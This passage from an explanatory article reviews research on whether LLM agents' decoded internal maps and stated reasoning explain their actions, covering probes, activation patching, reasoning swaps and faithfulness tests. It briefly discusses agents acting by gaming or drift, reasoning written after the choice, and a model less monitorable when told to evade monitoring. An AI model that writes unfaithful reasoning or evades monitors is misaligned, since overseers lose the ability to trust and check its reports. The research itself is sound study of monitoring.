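Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But their linear probe could hardly have succeeded. For each label, it computes a score of this form:

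- score = w · h + (a term that depends only on the coordinates)

The activations h are the same for every square in a grid, and each square's coordinate term is the same in every grid. The probe's score for "agent" relative to "open floor" therefore must rank the squares in the same order in every grid, wherever the agent is. A separate linear probe for each square, as in the Othello research, would be a fairer test.

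The map decoded from the model's activations was 75% accurate before reasoning, but only 60% accurate at the end of it. The next move became easier to decode, with another probe predicting it correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the surroundings to choosing an action. The model may not have lost the map, though, because it can still use the grid in its prompt.

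### A mistaken picture or a different goal

A researcher can use a decoded map to try to tell whether an agent has a mistaken picture of the world or is pursuing a different goal from the one intended. Suppose the goal location is above the agent, but the agent moves right. If the map shows the goal location on the right, the move fits the agent's mistaken picture. If the map correctly shows it above, the agent may be pursuing something else, such as a key. In the mug kitchen, a probe for cleanliness could similarly distinguish an agent that misread the record from one that represents the mug as dirty but puts it away because of gaming, misgeneralisation or drift.

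Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the true grid, 57.9% were right on the map, an average of the rates for the five grid sizes. By density, the rate ranged from 88.4% in nearly open grids to 37.4% in the densest mazes. They conclude that the agent's inaccurate picture of the grid, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explains a substantial share of its failures.

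Some of these matches would occur by chance, but the study gives no baseline. A map unrelated to the agent's internal representation would match a given wrong move about a quarter of the time if it had one best move, and about half the time if it had two, as when the goal lies diagonally across an open floor. A better baseline would be the true grid with random errors added until it was as inaccurate as the decoded map.

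Other figures in the study allow a partial check. The published percentages imply that 1,000 moves would divide roughly as follows.

| Where the move is right | 7×7 grids | 15×15 grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in the true grid and on the decoded map | 887 | 656 |
| only in the true grid | 86 | 131 |
| only on the decoded map | 13 | 128 |
| in neither | 14 | 85 |

If the decoded map matched the agent's internal picture of the grid and the agent acted on it, more moves should be correct only on the map than only in the true grid. The two counts are about equal on the largest grids, and on the smallest, moves correct only in the true grid are more than six times as common. The true grid fits the agent's moves at least as well as the map at every grid size. Many of the 57.9% could therefore be cases where a probe error happened to coincide with an agent error.

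Arghal and colleagues attribute the poor fit to choosing one position each for the agent and the goal from a blurred map. When they counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions, the maps fitted the agent's moves better than the true grid did. But accepting more positions makes more moves count as right regardless of what the agent represents internally, so this result also needs a baseline.

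### Did the probe find something the model uses?

The probe may have learned part of the map itself rather than reading it from the agent's internal representations. Because it receives coordinates, it can learn that the outermost squares are always walls, as they are in the grids printed in the prompts. These squares make up a third of an 11×11 grid. Arghal and colleagues don't report testing the map probe on a control task or an untrained network. They did vary the size of the probe that predicts upcoming moves, and the largest version wasn't the best, which is some evidence that this probe wasn't solving the mazes by itself.

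They also used activation patching to test whether the activations affect behaviour. They ran the model on two 7×7 grids that required different moves, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the move changed. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all layers at once did.

It is still unclear whether the agent acts on the map that the probe decodes. The model may use the map even though the single-layer edits failed, since other layers may restore the original information, as in Othello. Copying every layer succeeded, but doing this for the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, so it doesn't prove that the model uses the map.

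Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed up by testing the same model in a 9×9 grid with a key and a door. Their probe identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The estimate before reasoning was at most one step off in 95.5% of cases, so the activations contained the agent's rough location.

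They also consider a third explanation for a wrong move. An agent may have an accurate picture and the right preferences but fail to turn them into the right action. They estimate the agent's preferences from its choices, giving each state a value, and define:

- belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Both expected values use the probabilities decoded by the probe. Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is at square A and a 20% chance that it is at square B. Moving up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and moving right is worth 0.5 from A and 0.9 from B. The expected values are 0.8 for up and 0.58 for right, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.22.

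In states outside the probe's training data, the average gap fell from 0.316 before reasoning to 0.199 after, although the decoded location became less certain. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the link between the agent's internal representation and its actions more than the representation itself. The estimate is rough, because the inferred preferences predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after.

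### When stated reasoning is faithful

Written reasoning is easier to inspect than activations, but it explains an agent's action only if it is faithful, meaning that the action depends on the reasons given. If an agent writes "the mug is dirty, so I'll wash it", changing the reason to "the mug is clean" should lead it to put the mug away instead.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give a strict version of this definition in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a study of self-driving models. Changing one step of the reasoning must affect the action through the steps that follow, and the observation can influence the action only through the reasoning. They distinguish this from functional reasoning, which improves performance but may not be a true account of how the model chose.

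Agreement between a model's reasoning and its action doesn't show that the reasoning led to the action. The model could choose an action first and then write reasons that fit it. One study compared a model before and after reinforcement learning in 200 driving scenes. The model's predicted routes often improved even when its reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

### Measuring agreement

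Agreement between what an agent says and what it does is still worth measuring, since a mismatch can reveal an error. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested it with poker agents that had to state their decision on a labelled line before acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted differently from its stated decision in 0.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. When a program instead searched Haiku's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch rate was 26.4%, because reasoning often mentions several options and the program picked the wrong one.

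Errors were more common in the step from reasoning to decision. In a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify, the agent gave reasonable estimates and stated the right rule, then made a decision that the rule didn't support. In one hand, its own estimates and rule supported a raise, but it called because the hand seemed marginal. Nearly all such decisions were too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically reduced them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

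### Swapping the reasoning

To test whether an agent's actions depend on its stated reasoning, an experimenter has to change the reasoning and keep everything else the same. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this in *Computation, Not Memory*, using a small simulated file system where an agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and collected the model's reasoning for each.

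With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it acted on that reasoning and moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the record in front of it contradicted the reasoning. When the history changed but the reasoning stayed the same, the model's choice about moving the file changed in at most two pairs.

However, when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the reasoning's statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The action seems to have followed the stated plan more than the fact given to justify it. Similarly, the kitchen agent might still wash the mug if "the mug is dirty" were changed to "the mug is clean" but "so I'll wash it" were left in place.

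A correct statement of the facts didn't guarantee a correct action. When Qwen3-8B had an accurate table of every file's condition just before the command but didn't reason, it chose a locked file in 32 of 101 attempts to move or delete one. When it reasoned without the table, it did so in 3 of 52. If a file's lock had changed since it was last stated in the history, the model also tended to give the outdated value when asked about it and answering without reasoning.

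Okcu and colleagues found a similar split in their grid world. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked, though it may have worked this out only when asked. They also combined the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another. The model then gave a probability of 60–67% to the action that fitted the reasoning and 13–17% to the action it had chosen for the grid.

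Edits to the activations had much less effect. An edit designed to produce a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit of equal size. Even replacing all the activations at one layer for the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended move in only 20.8% of cases. These results don't show whether the map of the grid affects behaviour, because the edits targeted activations that predict how decided the model is.

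### Reasoning written after the choice

Some of the reasoning may come after the agent has settled on an action. Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning and made it choose immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text also contained a clear commitment, the preference almost always settled before that commitment appeared, by a median of 523 tokens. A different conclusion in the later text could still have changed the choice. When they added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in 62.5% of the cases where it had been at least 95% sure.

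*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a similar test on simulated robot tasks. It forces the robot's model to act after each reasoning step and measures how far that action is from the final action. A large distance suggests the remaining steps matter. With no reasoning, the action was already fairly close to the final one, probably because the model was based on an earlier model that acted without reasoning. A small distance doesn't prove the reasoning is false, since a model can reach the same action quickly or slowly for the same reason.

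### What each method can verify

Most of these experiments used small models, and the results may not hold for frontier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that its written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

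Probes are one candidate, but they answer a different question and require more access.

| Method | What it can verify | What it leaves open | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the reasoning | whether the stated facts match the record and the stated decision matches the action | whether the action depends on the reasons | the full reasoning text |
| Swap or edit the reasoning | whether the action depends on that text | what else influences the action | the ability to insert text into the reasoning |
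| Train a probe | whether a fact is decodable from the activations | whether the model uses it | activations and true labels |
| Edit the activations | whether those activations affect the action, if the edit works | whether the model uses the fact, if the edit fails | control over the model while it runs |

A customer who receives only a summary of the reasoning can't reliably do any of this. Outside researchers can use probes and activation edits on models with public weights, such as GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, but for most commercial models they need the developer's help. A probe also needs true labels, which a simulator can supply with almost no extra work.

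If the record is right in every training case, a probe trained to detect clean mugs may instead detect that the record lists a mug as clean, much like the "human simulator" in research on eliciting latent knowledge. The training set therefore needs cases like the jammed stain sensor, in which the record is wrong and other evidence in the input shows the error.

Suppose a probe trained this way indicates that the agent represents the mug as dirty, but the agent writes that the mug is clean and puts it away. This would be evidence that the agent didn't simply misread the mug's state, and a reason to doubt its stated reasoning. The researcher could then edit the same activations towards "clean" in a kitchen where the agent does wash a dirty mug, and see whether the agent stops washing it.
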